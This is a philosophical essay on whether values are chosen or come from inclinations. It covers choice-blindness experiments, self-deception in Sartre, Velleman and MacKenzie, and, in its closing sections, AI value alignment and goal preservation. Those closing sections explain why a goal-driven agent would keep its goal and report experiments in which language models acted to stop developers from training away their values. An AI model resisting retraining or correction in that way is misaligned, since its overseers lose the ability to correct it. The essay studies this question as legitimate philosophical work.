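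The study may show less than this. According to a commentary on Newell and Shanks's *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), people may have examined the stockings from left to right, following a rule of choosing the next pair if it was as good as the last. They would then favor the pairs on the right, but not because of their position as such. On this reading, people were partly correct to deny that position mattered, but they were also following a rule they didn't report. That result better supports the view that unnoticed standards guide our choices.

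Philosophers still disagree about what the study shows. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that skeptics have misidentified what introspection is supposed to be about in the stocking case. For example, a woman might know that the fourth pair seemed softer to her without knowing *why* it did. *Telling More Than We Can Know* itself quotes the psychologist George Mandler, who thought that in most of these cases only the products of mental processes are available to us.

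Of the two introspective arguments, the one from "nowhere" is about the process that led to a decision, which Nisbett and Wilson thought people couldn't observe. The argument about cruelty is mostly about a product, the person's present attitude to cruelty, and the stocking experiment doesn't suggest that he might be wrong about that.

Peter Carruthers is more skeptical about products too. In the National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (2011), he says we know our own thoughts by interpretation, much as we know other people's. The main difference is that we have extra evidence about ourselves, such as inner speech and mental images. If he is right, a person could misinterpret his own attitude to cruelty. But he would have plenty of evidence about it, including how he has felt whenever he saw someone suffer.

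### Giving reasons for a choice one didn't make

Nobody in the stocking study could have chosen the wrong pair, so Nisbett and Wilson could not directly catch a person giving a false reason. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to do this in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation. In three of the fifteen trials, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead.

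Participants noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time, or 26 percent when the researchers included people who claimed afterwards to have noticed something. The rest of the time, people explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. Psychologists call this choice blindness. Participants noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the two faces were very different.

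*How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) describes a second experiment, in which 80 participants detected a similar share of the swaps, 27.5 percent. The researchers had also compared what people said about swapped and unswapped photographs, and found no significant differences in how certain, specific or emotional the explanations were. They suspected that people make up their reasons even when nobody has tricked them. That doesn't follow from the similarity alone, since people who are sincerely mistaken about their reasons can sound just like people who are right.

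*Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that some people explained their choice by mentioning features that only the swapped face had, which can't have been why they chose the original. But some mentioned features that only the original face had, so they apparently remembered something about their real choice even while looking at the wrong photograph.

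These results give little support to either side. They make it risky to trust the student's explanation of his choice, whether he says that he loved his mother or that nothing decided it. But they don't show that participants had no reason when they first chose a face, since someone who later makes up a reason may have forgotten a real one. The experiments also tested taste in photographs, which few people regard as a value.

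### Moral opinions

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tried the trick on opinions that people are supposed to care about more. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked each to rate twelve statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general moral principles, and the others rated current issues such as government surveillance of email. The experimenters then asked them to turn back to the first page, read out some of their answers and explain them. By then, a slip of paper had stuck to the back of the clipboard, which reversed the meaning of two statements. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to read email now appeared to have agreed that it should be allowed to.

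Participants corrected slightly less than half of the reversals, and 69 percent of them accepted at least one. Fifty-three percent went on to argue unequivocally for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. Independent raters judged the transcripts without knowing the original answers. People with strong opinions on an issue were more likely to notice, but even when they had given the most extreme rating possible, they missed almost a third of the reversals. People who said they had strong moral convictions in general noticed no more often than anyone else.

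Hall and colleagues think this is a problem for theories that attribute our moral judgments to gut feelings. If participants had such feelings, a reversed statement should have felt wrong to them. A follower of Hume might answer that rating a statement on a survey needn't involve strong feeling. This reply is less convincing because participants also missed some reversals of statements they had given extreme ratings.

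One of the reversed principles concerned whether a society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity, or the other way around. Most people presumably value both. A person who defends one ranking after choosing the other needn't have given up either value and may, like Sartre's student, never have had a settled ranking. So the results fit the view that our inclinations often leave such rankings open, as Sartre's argument requires. They don't show that anyone settles a ranking by choosing, since these participants took their new ranking from a sheet of paper.

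The researchers didn't ask anyone to defend torturing people for fun. Until someone tries that, we can learn little from the experiment about people who can't bring themselves to value cruelty.

### Opinions that stay changed

A person might defend a reversed answer out of politeness and soon forget it. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) tests whether the change lasts. Participants took a survey on a tablet about issues such as whether the state should take over running Swedish schools. The tablet moved two of their answers to the other side of the scale. The researchers asked half the participants only to confirm the displayed answers, and the other half to explain them as well. Everyone answered the same questions again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week.

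In both experiments, which had 140 and 232 participants, people accepted about half of the altered answers as their own. The table gives the percentage of answers that were on the opposite side of the scale from the person's original answer.

| | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, accepted alterations | 73% | 41% |
| First experiment, unaltered answers | 11% | 12% |
| Second experiment, accepted alterations | 67% | 47% |
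| Second experiment, unaltered answers | 13% | 17% |

In the combined results, people who had explained the altered answers had shifted by about 20 points on a 100-point scale a week later, compared with about 10 points for those who had only confirmed them.

Strandberg and colleagues don't think the participants were irrational. A person who vaguely remembers holding one opinion, and then sees the opposite opinion recorded as her own answer, has two pieces of evidence about what she thinks, so it is reasonable for her to settle somewhere in between. On this explanation, she is finding out her attitude in Moran's sense, though from false evidence. But the people who gave reasons may also have been making up their minds, because they heard themselves give decent arguments for the new position. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. If the arguments caused the shift, one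 might expect people who argued for longer to shift further, but this didn't happen among those who accepted the altered answer.

This result partly fits Sartre's claim that the student's staying would make his love what it was, since these people's opinions came to match what they wrongly thought they had done. But the change depended on what they *believed* about their past choices, so the experiment doesn't show that choosing has any special power to create values. The result also challenges the view that steady inclinations lie behind our opinions, although the unaltered answers barely changed in a week.

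Other experiments suggest limits. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017), conducted in Argentina, found no change in how people intended to vote. Participants were also less confident about the altered answers, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration, so their original opinions seem to have partly survived. In *Depolarizing American voters*, participants corrected 12 percent of the alterations in an experiment that used a paper trick and 41 percent in one that used a computer. One suggested explanation is that people find it easier to believe that a computer has made a mistake. If so, these experiments partly measure how much people trust the record of their answers.

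Strandberg and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows whether the trick could make people more altruistic or patriotic. A view about who should run the schools usually rests on other values, so it isn't basic. Someone might change it and still care just as much about children's education.

### Remembering with help

In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) suspected that people do poorly in these experiments because they don't know how to observe their own choices. They repeated the face experiment with 30 management and engineering students. For one of the three swapped photographs, the interviewer first left the photograph face down and helped the student relive the moment of choosing. She asked what the student had looked at first, what happened next, and how the student knew that the decision was made, but she never asked why the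 student had chosen that face.

After these interviews, participants detected 80 percent of the swaps, compared with 33 percent without an interview. They also described how they had chosen. One participant, for example, had imagined how the woman would react if he said hello. Without an interview, participants talked about the face instead, saying for example that the woman was smiling.

This is the best evidence for introspection among these experiments, but it has weaknesses. The interviewer knew which photographs were swapped. Petitmengin and colleagues respond that they checked the transcripts for hints about the faces, but a transcript doesn't record a tone of voice or a raised eyebrow. The interviews also lasted 17 to 45 minutes, while an ordinary explanation took a minute at most. Perhaps anyone who spends half an hour thinking about a face will remember it better. Remembering which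 face you chose is also easier than knowing what made you choose it.

If the method works, it counts against the argument that a decision had no source. The student might say that nothing settled the matter, and then recall, with a patient interviewer's help, that he had pictured his mother opening the door to an empty house just before he decided. That memory wouldn't prove that the picture guided him, but it would be a good place to start looking for the source of his decision.

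Bitbol and Petitmengin (2013), in *On the possibility and reality of introspection*, accept that one person's report may be flawed as a complete and objective account of what went on in his mind. This undermines the argument from "nowhere," which depends on the report being complete. The argument about cruelty depends only on the person being right that he tried to value cruelty and failed, even if he leaves out some of what happened when he tried.

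### Whether choosing changes what people like

Psychologists have also asked whether people come to like a thing more because they chose it. In 1956, Jack Brehm had women rate household appliances and then choose one of two to keep. When they rated the appliances again, they tended to like the chosen one more than before and the rejected one less. This seems to support the view that a choice can create an attachment, which Chang holds, and which Sartre holds about feelings.

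Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that the same pattern could appear even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a woman gives a toaster and a coffee maker the same rating, but really likes the toaster slightly more. Her ratings can hide this difference because each one equals her true liking plus some random error. If she then chooses the toaster, her choice is evidence of the preference she already had. When she rates both items again, the errors are new, so on average the toaster will come out ahead.

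Chen and Risen checked this by having some people rate everything twice before choosing. The ratings still moved apart in the direction of the later choice, which can't have caused the movement. So Brehm's experiment doesn't show that choice changes preferences. Later studies used designs that account for this problem, and Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman still found an effect of choice on preferences when they pooled such studies in 2021.

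Swapped photographs avoid the problem in another way. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) report in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people in earlier experiments came to like a face more just after they mistook it for the one they had chosen. They had actually rejected that face, so an existing preference would have lowered their ratings of it. But Strandberg and colleagues report that the effect Taya and colleagues themselves found with faces had disappeared a week later. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), people even rejected the outcome they had wanted when they reached it through an incorrect action, and this also changed their later preferences. Here too, people's preferences followed what they believed they had chosen.

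A related test has counted against the idea that free choice matters. In the classic version, experimenters ask people to write an essay against their own opinion. Some are told they are free to refuse, and others are given no choice. Cognitive dissonance theory predicts that those who freely agree will change their opinion more, because they can't blame anyone else for what they wrote. In 2024, a team led by David Vaidis tried this in 39 laboratories with nearly 5,000 people. Those who were free to refuse changed their opinions no more, on the whole, than those who weren't. But both groups moved towards the position they had defended, compared with people who wrote about something neutral.

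Arguing for a position seems to have mattered more than choosing to argue for it. This fits what happened with the tablet, where people who gave reasons shifted furthest. If the same applies to values, two years of explaining to other soldiers why he came may do more to make the student a patriot than his decision to leave. This gives some support to Callard, who thinks people acquire values by working at them. But the evidence comes from essays and appliances. Brehm's participants also already liked what they were choosing between, as the student already cared about both his mother and his country.

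### Twins

Genetic influence on values would be surprising if values came from nowhere, or only from free choices. To test for it, researchers compare identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. A simple estimate of heritability doubles the difference between the two correlations. For example, if identical twins' scores on a value correlate at 0.4 and fraternal twins' scores at 0.2, the estimate is 0.4, meaning that genetic differences account for 40 percent of the variation between people. Keller, Bouchard and colleagues reported roughly that figure in 1992 for work values, such as how much people prize achievement or comfort. This supports the view that inclinations we didn't choose influence our values, but it doesn't show that anyone is unable to reject a value. Heritability describes differences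 within a population, and it can change when people's circumstances change. A man may inherit a quick temper, which makes him more likely to admire revenge, and still come to think that revenge is beneath him. Heritability can also understate the influence of genes. Nearly everyone wants to stay alive, so that desire varies little between people, and its heritability could be close to zero even if our genes are entirely responsible for it.

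## Self-deception: the charge each side brings against the other

In the experiments with swapped photographs, people gave false accounts of their choices but had nothing to gain by it. Philosophers who disagree about where values come from often suspect that such accounts have a motive. Sartre will suspect the student of hiding his freedom from himself if he says that he couldn't leave his mother. If he says instead that nothing decided the matter, Velleman will suspect that he hasn't looked hard enough at what moved him.

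### How people deceive themselves

Roughly, a person deceives herself when her desires or fears lead her to believe something against the evidence she has. MacKenzie's *Self-Deception as a Moral Failure* gives the example of Florence Foster Jenkins, a New York socialite who loved opera and couldn't sing. She had no trouble judging other performers. But she surrounded herself with flatterers and blamed her terrible reviews on jealousy, and she eventually sang at Carnegie Hall to an audience that roared with laughter.

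Some philosophers think that people deceive themselves much as they deceive others, which looks paradoxical. To hide the truth from herself, Florence would have to know that she sang badly, but to believe the lie she would have to not know it. She would also need a plan that could work only if she didn't notice it. Philosophers who accept this model usually divide the mind, so that one part can deceive another. Sartre objected to Freud's version, in which a censor keeps painful thoughts out of consciousness. The censor has to recognize a thought to keep it out, so it must know the truth and hide that knowledge from itself, which is the same paradox within the censor.

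Alfred Mele avoids the paradox by denying that self-deceivers need to intend anything. On his account, Florence's desire to be a good singer biased how she handled the evidence, and the bias led her to a false belief that her evidence didn't support. She might have paid more attention to applause than to laughter, or asked only her friends what they thought. She need never have believed she sang badly. Mele's account seems right about most ordinary cases, but it doesn't explain why some desires bias us and others don't. MacKenzie, who sympathizes with this kind of account, doesn't claim to explain that either.

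Sartre rejects the divided mind, but he also thinks self-deceivers are *doing* something and are responsible for it. He relies on a kind of self-awareness that doesn't involve thinking about oneself. Wrathall and von Knobelsdorff (2026), in *‘A Perpetually Disintegrating Synthesis’*, explain this with his example of counting the cigarettes in a case. The man counting them is thinking about the cigarettes, but if asked what he is doing, he can answer at once that he is counting. Perhaps a person can likewise avoid a thought without thinking about avoiding it. The comparison is limited, though, because a self-deceiver asked what he was doing wouldn't answer that he was hiding something from himself.

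### The waiter and the gambler

Sartre's charge against someone who says "I can't help what I value" goes roughly as follows.

1. A value guides a person only as long as he treats it as worth following.
2. Treating it that way is something he does, and he could stop.
3. So when he says that he can't help having the value, he is describing something he does as if it were a fact of nature.
4. He has a motive for describing it that way, because nobody would hold him responsible for a fact of nature.

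Sartre uses the example of a gambler to support the first step. Near the tables, the gambler finds that he has to make up his mind again. Sartre thinks this discovery frightens him, because no decision he made yesterday can settle what he does today.

But a resolution is easy to lose. The gambler's craving lasted overnight without any effort on his part, though he would have been glad to be rid of it. Sartre can say that the craving moves the gambler only if he lets it. That may be true, but the gambler noticed at the tables that his resolution had weakened while his craving hadn't, and he couldn't have learned Sartre's claim from that.

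The waiter illustrates the third step. He walks a little too quickly, leans towards the customers too attentively, and moves almost like a machine. As Wrathall and von Knobelsdorff explain, Sartre thinks the man wants to be a waiter as simply and completely as a table is a table. He acts as though his job gives him no choice but to get up at five, even though he could stay in bed and be fired.

Wrathall and von Knobelsdorff distinguish two things we might mean by saying that the waiter "is" a waiter. We might mean only that he has the job, which is true, or that the job defines him, which doesn't follow. People can also be defined partly by what they aren't yet, as a student is by the degree she hopes to get. On this reading, the waiter's mistake is to think that having the job settles who he is.

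Whether this waiter makes the mistake is less clear. *Bad Faith and Sartre's Waiter* observes that the example is supposed to be obvious but becomes less so as we examine it. He might be exaggerating because it amuses him or gets him better tips. Sartre says that the man is playing at being a waiter, and people who are playing usually know it. *Bad Faith and the Other* defends the usual reading, that he is in bad faith, but acknowledges that commentators disagree about what the example is meant to convey. To decide, we would have to know what he thinks about his job, which we can't learn from the way he walks.

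The main dispute is over the second step. Frankfurt would deny that Luther could have stopped caring about his faith by deciding to. If Frankfurt is right, Luther was telling the truth when he said he could do no other, and was not deceiving himself. So Sartre can't accuse Luther of bad faith until he has shown that Luther's values were up to him, which is what the accusation was supposed to help establish.

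### Sincerity

Sartre thinks that even being frank about oneself can be bad faith. A man who says, "I'm a coward, and I admit it," can treat his cowardice as a fixed property, like the roundness of a table, and so excuse himself from doing anything about it. At the same time, he can take credit for being the honest person who looks down on the coward.

Sartre's objection seems to apply to some confessions but not to honesty in general. A husband who reads his wife's letters and then says "I'm just a jealous person" is often asking her to stop complaining. He could instead say that he has often been jealous and probably will be again unless he does something about it. That would be just as sincere, and it wouldn't treat his jealousy as fixed.

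Sartre's readers disagree about whether he recommends good faith. Joseph Catalano and Ronald Santoni think he does, and they understand good faith as facing one's freedom instead of fleeing from it. Wrathall and von Knobelsdorff argue that he considers good faith no better than bad faith, and that he is right. In their view, the alternative to both is authenticity, which means acting in the knowledge that the contradictions in who one is will never go away.

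If this reading of Sartre is right, his charge is very hard to answer. Someone who denies being a coward may be in bad faith, and so may someone who admits it, so nothing either says about himself could clear him. Brown's *Sartre and the Modality of Bad Faith* (2024) discusses a related debate about how common bad faith is in everyday life. On one reading, which Sartre's example of the waiter seems to support, bad faith is temporary and people can avoid it. If nobody could avoid it, Sartre's defenders would be in bad faith too, and the charge would give us no reason to believe them rather than Frankfurt.

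### Deliberation and the original project

Sartre also claims in *Being and Nothingness* that by the time a person deliberates, "the chips are down." He thinks considerations get their weight from ends the person has already chosen. If the student sits up all night comparing his mother's loneliness with the needs of the Free French, he is using weights he set earlier, and the result won't surprise him for long.

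Some deliberation only justifies a decision already made. A man who has fallen in love with a house may list its pros and cons and keep adding to the list until the pros outweigh the cons. But a woman comparing two apartments may find that the one with the lower rent costs more once she includes train fares, and change her mind. Sartre could answer that she had already chosen to save money. In that case he means only that deliberation doesn't give us our ultimate ends, and Hume agreed. Hume would say that a passion came before the deliberation, while Sartre would say that a choice did. Both would expect people to begin deliberating with their minds partly made up.

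The earlier choice belongs to what Sartre calls a person's original project, his basic way of relating to himself and the world. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Paul Sartre*, this project comes from a spontaneous original choice. The person needn't have deliberated about it or put it into words, but Sartre thinks we can see it in how he acts and feels. The hiker gives in to his tiredness, while his companion, who is just as tired, rather enjoys it because he sees it as part of conquering the mountain. Sartre explains this difference by their projects.

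The original project looks much like the constraint that Sartre wanted to get rid of. It comes before the person's particular choices, it determines which considerations matter to him, and he can't remember adopting it. Williams says much the same about the motivational set. Sartre answers that the person keeps the project going at every moment and could abandon it at any time through a "radical conversion."

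But if the hiker's reasons all come from his project, he has no reason to give it up. If he is unhappy with it because he wants his friends' respect, he has a desire that the project didn't create, and this desire would guide his conversion. He might also convert for no reason, but then Taylor's complaint about throwing oneself one way would apply.

Sartre's claim that the hiker keeps renewing his project is also hard to test. A man who has never noticed himself renewing anything, and who fails whenever he tries to live differently, looks just like a man with a stubborn disposition. Conversions happen, but converts usually say they came to see something, and seldom say they chose to see it. So the original project seems to bring back a constraint, unless Sartre can give a reason to call it a choice besides the fact that his theory requires it.

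### Velleman's charge

Velleman thinks that people who feel radically free are deceiving themselves. His *Practical Reflection*, first published in 1989, compares an agent to someone looking in a mirror, who is both trying to see their face and presenting it to be seen. People want to understand what they do, and they also try to act in ways they will understand. For Velleman, practical reasoning is the attempt to work out which action would make sense to the agent.

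To ask which action would make sense, a person has to look at her own motives, and while she does so she may feel as if she stood outside them all. In a passage that Cohen quotes, Velleman calls this a "pretense of detachment" and says that the existentialist takes it too seriously. He blames the feeling of freedom on a failure of self-inquiry. On his view, if the student looked harder, he would find the motives that were moving him all along.

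As it stands, this is a charge of carelessness. A person who doesn't look in a drawer isn't deceiving himself about what is in it. To accuse the student of self-deception, Velleman would have to add that the student had a motive for not looking. For example, the student may have been afraid of fighting, and would rather believe that he freely chose his mother than that he was scared.

Velleman also has an explanation of the feeling that requires no such motive. When a waitress asks what you will have, you can say "the soup" or "the fish," and whichever you say will be true, because you will get what you say. The evidence therefore leaves you free to predict either one. People may confuse this with a freedom from causes. If this explanation is right, the feeling would come naturally to someone who was perfectly honest with himself, but it would still be a poor guide to whether anything was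 influencing him.

### Why neither charge settles the dispute

Sartre and Velleman can each explain away any testimony that favors the other. If the student says, "I tried to leave and couldn't," Sartre can reply that the student finds this comforting because it frees him from blame for staying. If the student says instead, "Nothing made me stay. I chose to," Velleman can reply that he finds this comforting because it lets him feel in control of his life and avoid looking closely at his fears.

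Both motives are real. Sartre suggested as early as 1936 that people fear their own freedom and imagine a fixed self partly to protect themselves from it. Many people also like to think that they made themselves. But a belief that someone has a motive to hold can still be true. A mother who desperately wants her son to be innocent may be biased, but he may still be innocent.

We can't tell from the student's words which explanation is right, because people who really can't leave say that they can't, and so do people who would rather not find out. Cohen says in a note that our interpretations of ourselves should count as evidence, but with limited weight. That seems fair, and it applies equally to both reports.

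Both philosophers also need more than a few convincing cases of self-deception. Sartre's general view requires that nobody who says "I can't help valuing this" is right, and Velleman has to show that everyone who feels radically free has overlooked something. The two charges could easily both be true of different people, or even of one person at different times. The student might exaggerate his freedom when he is proud of having stayed and exaggerate his helplessness when he is ashamed of it.

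### "It's just who I am"

To support the charge in a particular case, we need evidence that the person has handled the facts in a biased way. Suppose Helen has been a trial lawyer for twenty years. Her husband suggests she quit and open the bookshop they used to talk about, and she answers, "I can't. Being a lawyer is just who I am."

She might mean that she is proud of the work and intends to continue, as someone might say "I'm a union man" when asked to cross a picket line. Sartre has grounds for complaint only if she means that she has no choice, because then she would be hiding her decision behind her nature.

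If she does mean that, we can look for evidence she ignores. Perhaps she spent eight months on leave, was very happy, and hardly thought about the courts, but now remembers only the week when she was bored. Perhaps she tells her junior colleagues that anyone can change careers at forty-five. It would be especially revealing if she said "it's just who I am" only when someone proposed that she leave, and never when a judge retired and she could take on more cases. If her firm closed with a generous payout, and within a month she was telling people that she had always been a bookseller at heart, Sartre's charge would look very plausible.

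Other facts would clear her of self-deception. She might have left the law twice, once for a better-paid job, and come back each time because she was miserable. She might freely admit that her career has been bad for her marriage, and wish she cared less about her work. If her old friends had also predicted both returns, we would have good reason to believe her.

The same history could support Velleman's charge if Helen, after leaving the law twice and coming back twice, said the opposite: that she could quit tomorrow and simply chooses the law afresh every morning. If she also changes the subject whenever anyone mentions her father, a judge who never praised her, she is probably avoiding the question of what keeps her there.

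Helen's past is good evidence about whether her *report* is biased, even if, as Sartre would say, it can't settle what she is free to do now, just as the gambler's resolution couldn't. She may have deceived herself about her happy months on leave and still be unable to give up the law. Her belief that she can't give it up would then be true but held for bad reasons, so showing that she is biased wouldn't show that her values are up to her.

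Finding out that Helen is wrong isn't enough either. The people who chose between identical stockings had no motive for the false explanations they gave, so we also need signs that her mistake serves a purpose. One sign is that she stops making it once it no longer helps her.

### Whether self-deceivers already have values

MacKenzie argues that people deceive themselves only where they already value something. After work, MacKenzie often wants to watch *The Great British Bake Off* and has a much weaker desire to see *Last Year at Marienbad*, an acclaimed art film. MacKenzie has put off the film for more than five years while sincerely believing that the time to watch it would come soon. MacKenzie wants to be someone who appreciates art films but wouldn't mind losing the desire to watch the baking show, so only the film prompts this self-deception.

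More generally, self-deception protects us from painful truths, and a truth is painful only if we value its opposite. MacKenzie can't sing either, but was never bothered by it. Self-deception also reflects our values when it makes things seem worse than they are. A hypochondriac who takes every freckle for cancer shows how much she values her health.

An alcoholic who believes she can stop after one drink might seem to be a counterexample, because she wants the drink but may not value drinking at all. MacKenzie could answer that the alcoholic values self-control, since otherwise she would just drink and not bother with the belief. This is plausible in her case, but the general claim is hard to refute because it is so easy to find some value behind any belief a person would like to hold.

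If MacKenzie is right, there is a problem for Sartre, who thinks that people flee from their freedom into bad faith. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a person's original choice may itself lead to a project of self-deception. But someone making a truly original choice wouldn't value anything yet, so he would have no reason to find his freedom painful and no motive for hiding it. Sartre could say that everyone finds freedom frightening just because they are conscious. But then everyone would have a fear that nobody chose, and that fear would incline them towards certain pictures of themselves.

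MacKenzie's view doesn't show that inclinations are the source of our values, though. It concerns what people must value before they can deceive themselves, and they might have chosen those values. MacKenzie even describes our values as products of our judgments about what and how to value. Sartre could accept MacKenzie's view for every case of self-deception after the first choice. He would only have to give up the idea that the first choice could be in bad faith.

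### Whether following one's cares requires honesty

Frankfurt tells people to work out how to live from what they care about, and someone who is wrong about what she cares about will probably do this badly. What she cares about can affect her without her knowing it. MacKenzie describes a person who is proud of having working-class tastes but secretly, and with embarrassment, watches every art film available. That person lives by a value without endorsing it. A man could be unable to leave his village because he loves it, while telling everyone that he stays for the cheap rent. His love limits what he can will whether or not he admits it. But if he has to decide where to live, he will compare rents, and he may accept a job elsewhere that he can't bring himself to start.

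MacKenzie argues that we ought to be honest with ourselves about such things. Valuing something *properly*, in MacKenzie's sense, means both endorsing it and living by it.

1. When we deceive ourselves, we do so about something we value.
2. If we value something, we are under rational pressure to value it properly.
3. If we deceive ourselves about it, we don't value it properly.
4. So if we value something, we are under rational pressure not to deceive ourselves about it.

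Florence shows why the third step is plausible. She loved opera, but she overestimated her voice and took on arias that became comic when she sang them. Similarly, a man who can't bear to think that his marriage is in trouble won't try to mend it. MacKenzie adds that someone who values a thing should want to know how she is doing at it, and should be open to disappointment as well as joy. Florence protected herself from disappointment, so she missed part of what it is to care about singing.

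But a little self-deception sometimes helps. A new comedian who overrates her chances may get on stage, survive some terrible evenings and eventually become funny, when an honest estimate would have kept her at home. MacKenzie replies that her early performances were still the opposite of what she valued, and that she could reasonably wish she had been both brave and clear-sighted. That is true, but it doesn't show that she would have done better without the self-deception. If she wouldn't have been brave enough to perform with an honest view of her chances, deceiving herself served her love of comedy quite well. MacKenzie allows that it may have been good for her on the whole, so other considerations must be able to outweigh the pressure to be honest.

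A person can resolve this kind of rational pressure in two ways, as with the requirement to take the means to one's ends. Florence could face the truth about her voice, or she could stop wanting to be a good singer, and then she would have nothing to hide. If Frankfurt is right, she can't just decide to stop wanting it, so honesty may be her only option in practice.

MacKenzie thinks honesty is a moral matter as well. We owe other people's considered values some respect just because they are theirs, and MacKenzie argues that we owe the same to our own. But this is harder to accept when the values are bad. A man who wrongly believes he is a great seducer may do less harm than one who sees his failures clearly and tries to become a better seducer. MacKenzie agrees that other moral considerations can outweigh the duty to avoid self-deception.

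In his lecture, Sartre imagines someone asking why he shouldn't deceive himself if he chooses to. Sartre replies that there is no reason why he shouldn't, but that the person is still deceiving himself, and that only good faith is consistent. MacKenzie's argument could supply the reason Sartre says is missing. If the student really values his mother's happiness, he has reason to find out whether he is staying for her sake or because he is afraid to go, since he may be less good company for her if he is frightened. He has this reason because of something he already values, whether or not he has chosen to value honesty.

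## How artificial reasoning systems come to hold values

If people can sometimes choose a basic value without a criterion, a machine with the same intellectual abilities might be able to as well. Tubert and the philosopher Justin Tiehen think so, and they see this as a problem for anyone who wants to build such a machine and be sure of its values. Some others think a machine would keep whatever goal it started with, and others think no existing machine has values of its own.

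### The argument from existential choice

Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence, a system that would match or exceed people at most or all intellectual tasks. They also want to align it, which means getting it to act on values that people accept. In "Existentialist Risk and Value Misalignment" (2024), Tubert and Tiehen argue that these aims are in tension because people can make existential choices, which change what they most deeply value. The following steps roughly reconstruct their argument.

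1. A generally intelligent system would have the intellectual abilities that people have.
2. People can make existential choices.
3. They can do so because of their intellectual abilities, not because of some separate human peculiarity.
4. So a generally intelligent system could make existential choices.
5. A system that can make existential choices can reject the values its designers gave it.
6. So nobody can guarantee that a generally intelligent system will keep those values.

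*Existentialist Risk*, Blackman's podcast episode with the two philosophers, summarizes them as arguing that alignment is impossible. The steps above support only the weaker claim that nobody can guarantee it. A mother may be able to abandon her children yet never come close to doing so, and her friends are right to trust her with them. Designers could likewise accept a system that was able to reject its values if it was about as unlikely to do so as she is.

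The third step is the hardest to assess. In its favor, a system that can judge whether a plan is fair can presumably also judge whether its own instructions are fair. Sparks, in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, argues that a machine can't be both generally intelligent and good unless it makes its own moral judgments. But being able to judge a value is different from being able to exchange it for another. Callard's feminist concluded that she ought to care about political activism but remained indifferent to it. And if Frankfurt is right, Luther's inability to recant was not a defect in his intelligence. Tubert and Tiehen could answer that a person needs to be able to reject only *some* of her values. Designers would then want to know whether the values they care about are among those a system could reject, which the argument doesn't establish.

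The second step raises the dispute about Sartre's student. A follower of Hume will say that an apparent existential choice is one inclination outweighing another. This might not reassure the designers much, because a system's values could change without any choice. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) says that a generally intelligent agent's initial values could change as it learns from a complex environment, much as the man who moved to the city gradually stopped missing his village. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) reaches a conclusion close to Tubert and Tiehen's without mentioning existential choice. It holds that even if people created artificial moral agents, nothing would guarantee that those agents shared our values.

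### Why an agent might keep its goal

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a reason to expect the opposite. Suppose an agent predicts the future each possible action would lead to, scores that future by its present goal, and takes the action with the highest score. Changing its goal is also an action, so the agent scores that by its present goal too.

Suppose a city puts such a system in charge of its elm trees, with the single goal of having as many living elms as possible in ten years. The system considers replacing this goal with the goal of repairing bridges. If it keeps the elm goal, it expects 900 living elms. If it switches, it expects to repair 60 bridges and neglect the trees, leaving 200 elms. It compares these outcomes by its current goal, which counts only living elms, so it keeps that goal. After switching, it would have judged the 60 repaired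 bridges a success, but it doesn't use that standard when it decides.

The tendency has exceptions. If a bridge company offered to plant and look after 1,000 extra elms on condition that the system took up bridge repair, switching would score 1,200, so the system would switch. The city could also have given the system a different goal from the start, such as doing whatever the council currently wants. A new instruction from the council wouldn't threaten that goal, because following it would achieve the goal.

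The elm system avoids Williams's difficulty about which values to use in judging a change of values, since its design settles the standard. Tubert and Tiehen can object that this is what is wrong with it, because a system that can only work out how to get more elms can't evaluate whether elms matter, as people can.

A defender of goal preservation will reply that the system might discuss the question very well without changing its goal. It could read everything written about the value of trees, explain the case for bridges better than any engineer, and still judge possible futures by how many elms they contain. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) compares this with Hume's view that skill in finding means is compatible with any final end, and contrasts it with Derek Parfit and Peter Singer's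 hope that reasoning well might lead to moral insight.

Tubert and Tiehen also deny that intelligence leads to any particular values, so the orthogonality thesis threatens their view less than it seems to. They disagree with Bostrom about whether intelligence brings the ability to change values without existing values prompting the change. I can't find a contradiction in the idea of a brilliant system that only ever counts elms, so premise 3 seems false of some possible machines. It might still be true of machines whose intelligence resembles ours more closely, perhaps because they learned to think from us.

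### How training shapes a language model

Developers train today's language models rather than writing a goal into them and having them score possible futures against it. In pretraining, a model predicts what comes next in an enormous quantity of human writing. After each prediction, an algorithm slightly adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, to make the text that actually came next more probable. The model learns grammar and facts this way, as well as how people praise, blame and excuse one another.

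At this stage, a model can continue a sermon or a poisoner's diary. Later training makes it much more likely to answer as a helpful assistant would. In one common method, people choose the better of two answers to the same question, and training shifts the model's weights towards the kind they prefer. In another, the model criticizes and revises its own answers using a written set of principles, then trains on the revisions. Both methods change how probable various responses are. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, stresses that neither programs in a rule that the model has to execute.

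A language model has no single goal that anyone could look up in its code, so whether it resembles the elm system is an empirical question. In some experiments that Sekatskaya describes, models acted to stop developers from training away values they had acquired in earlier training, roughly as Omohundro and Bostrom would predict.

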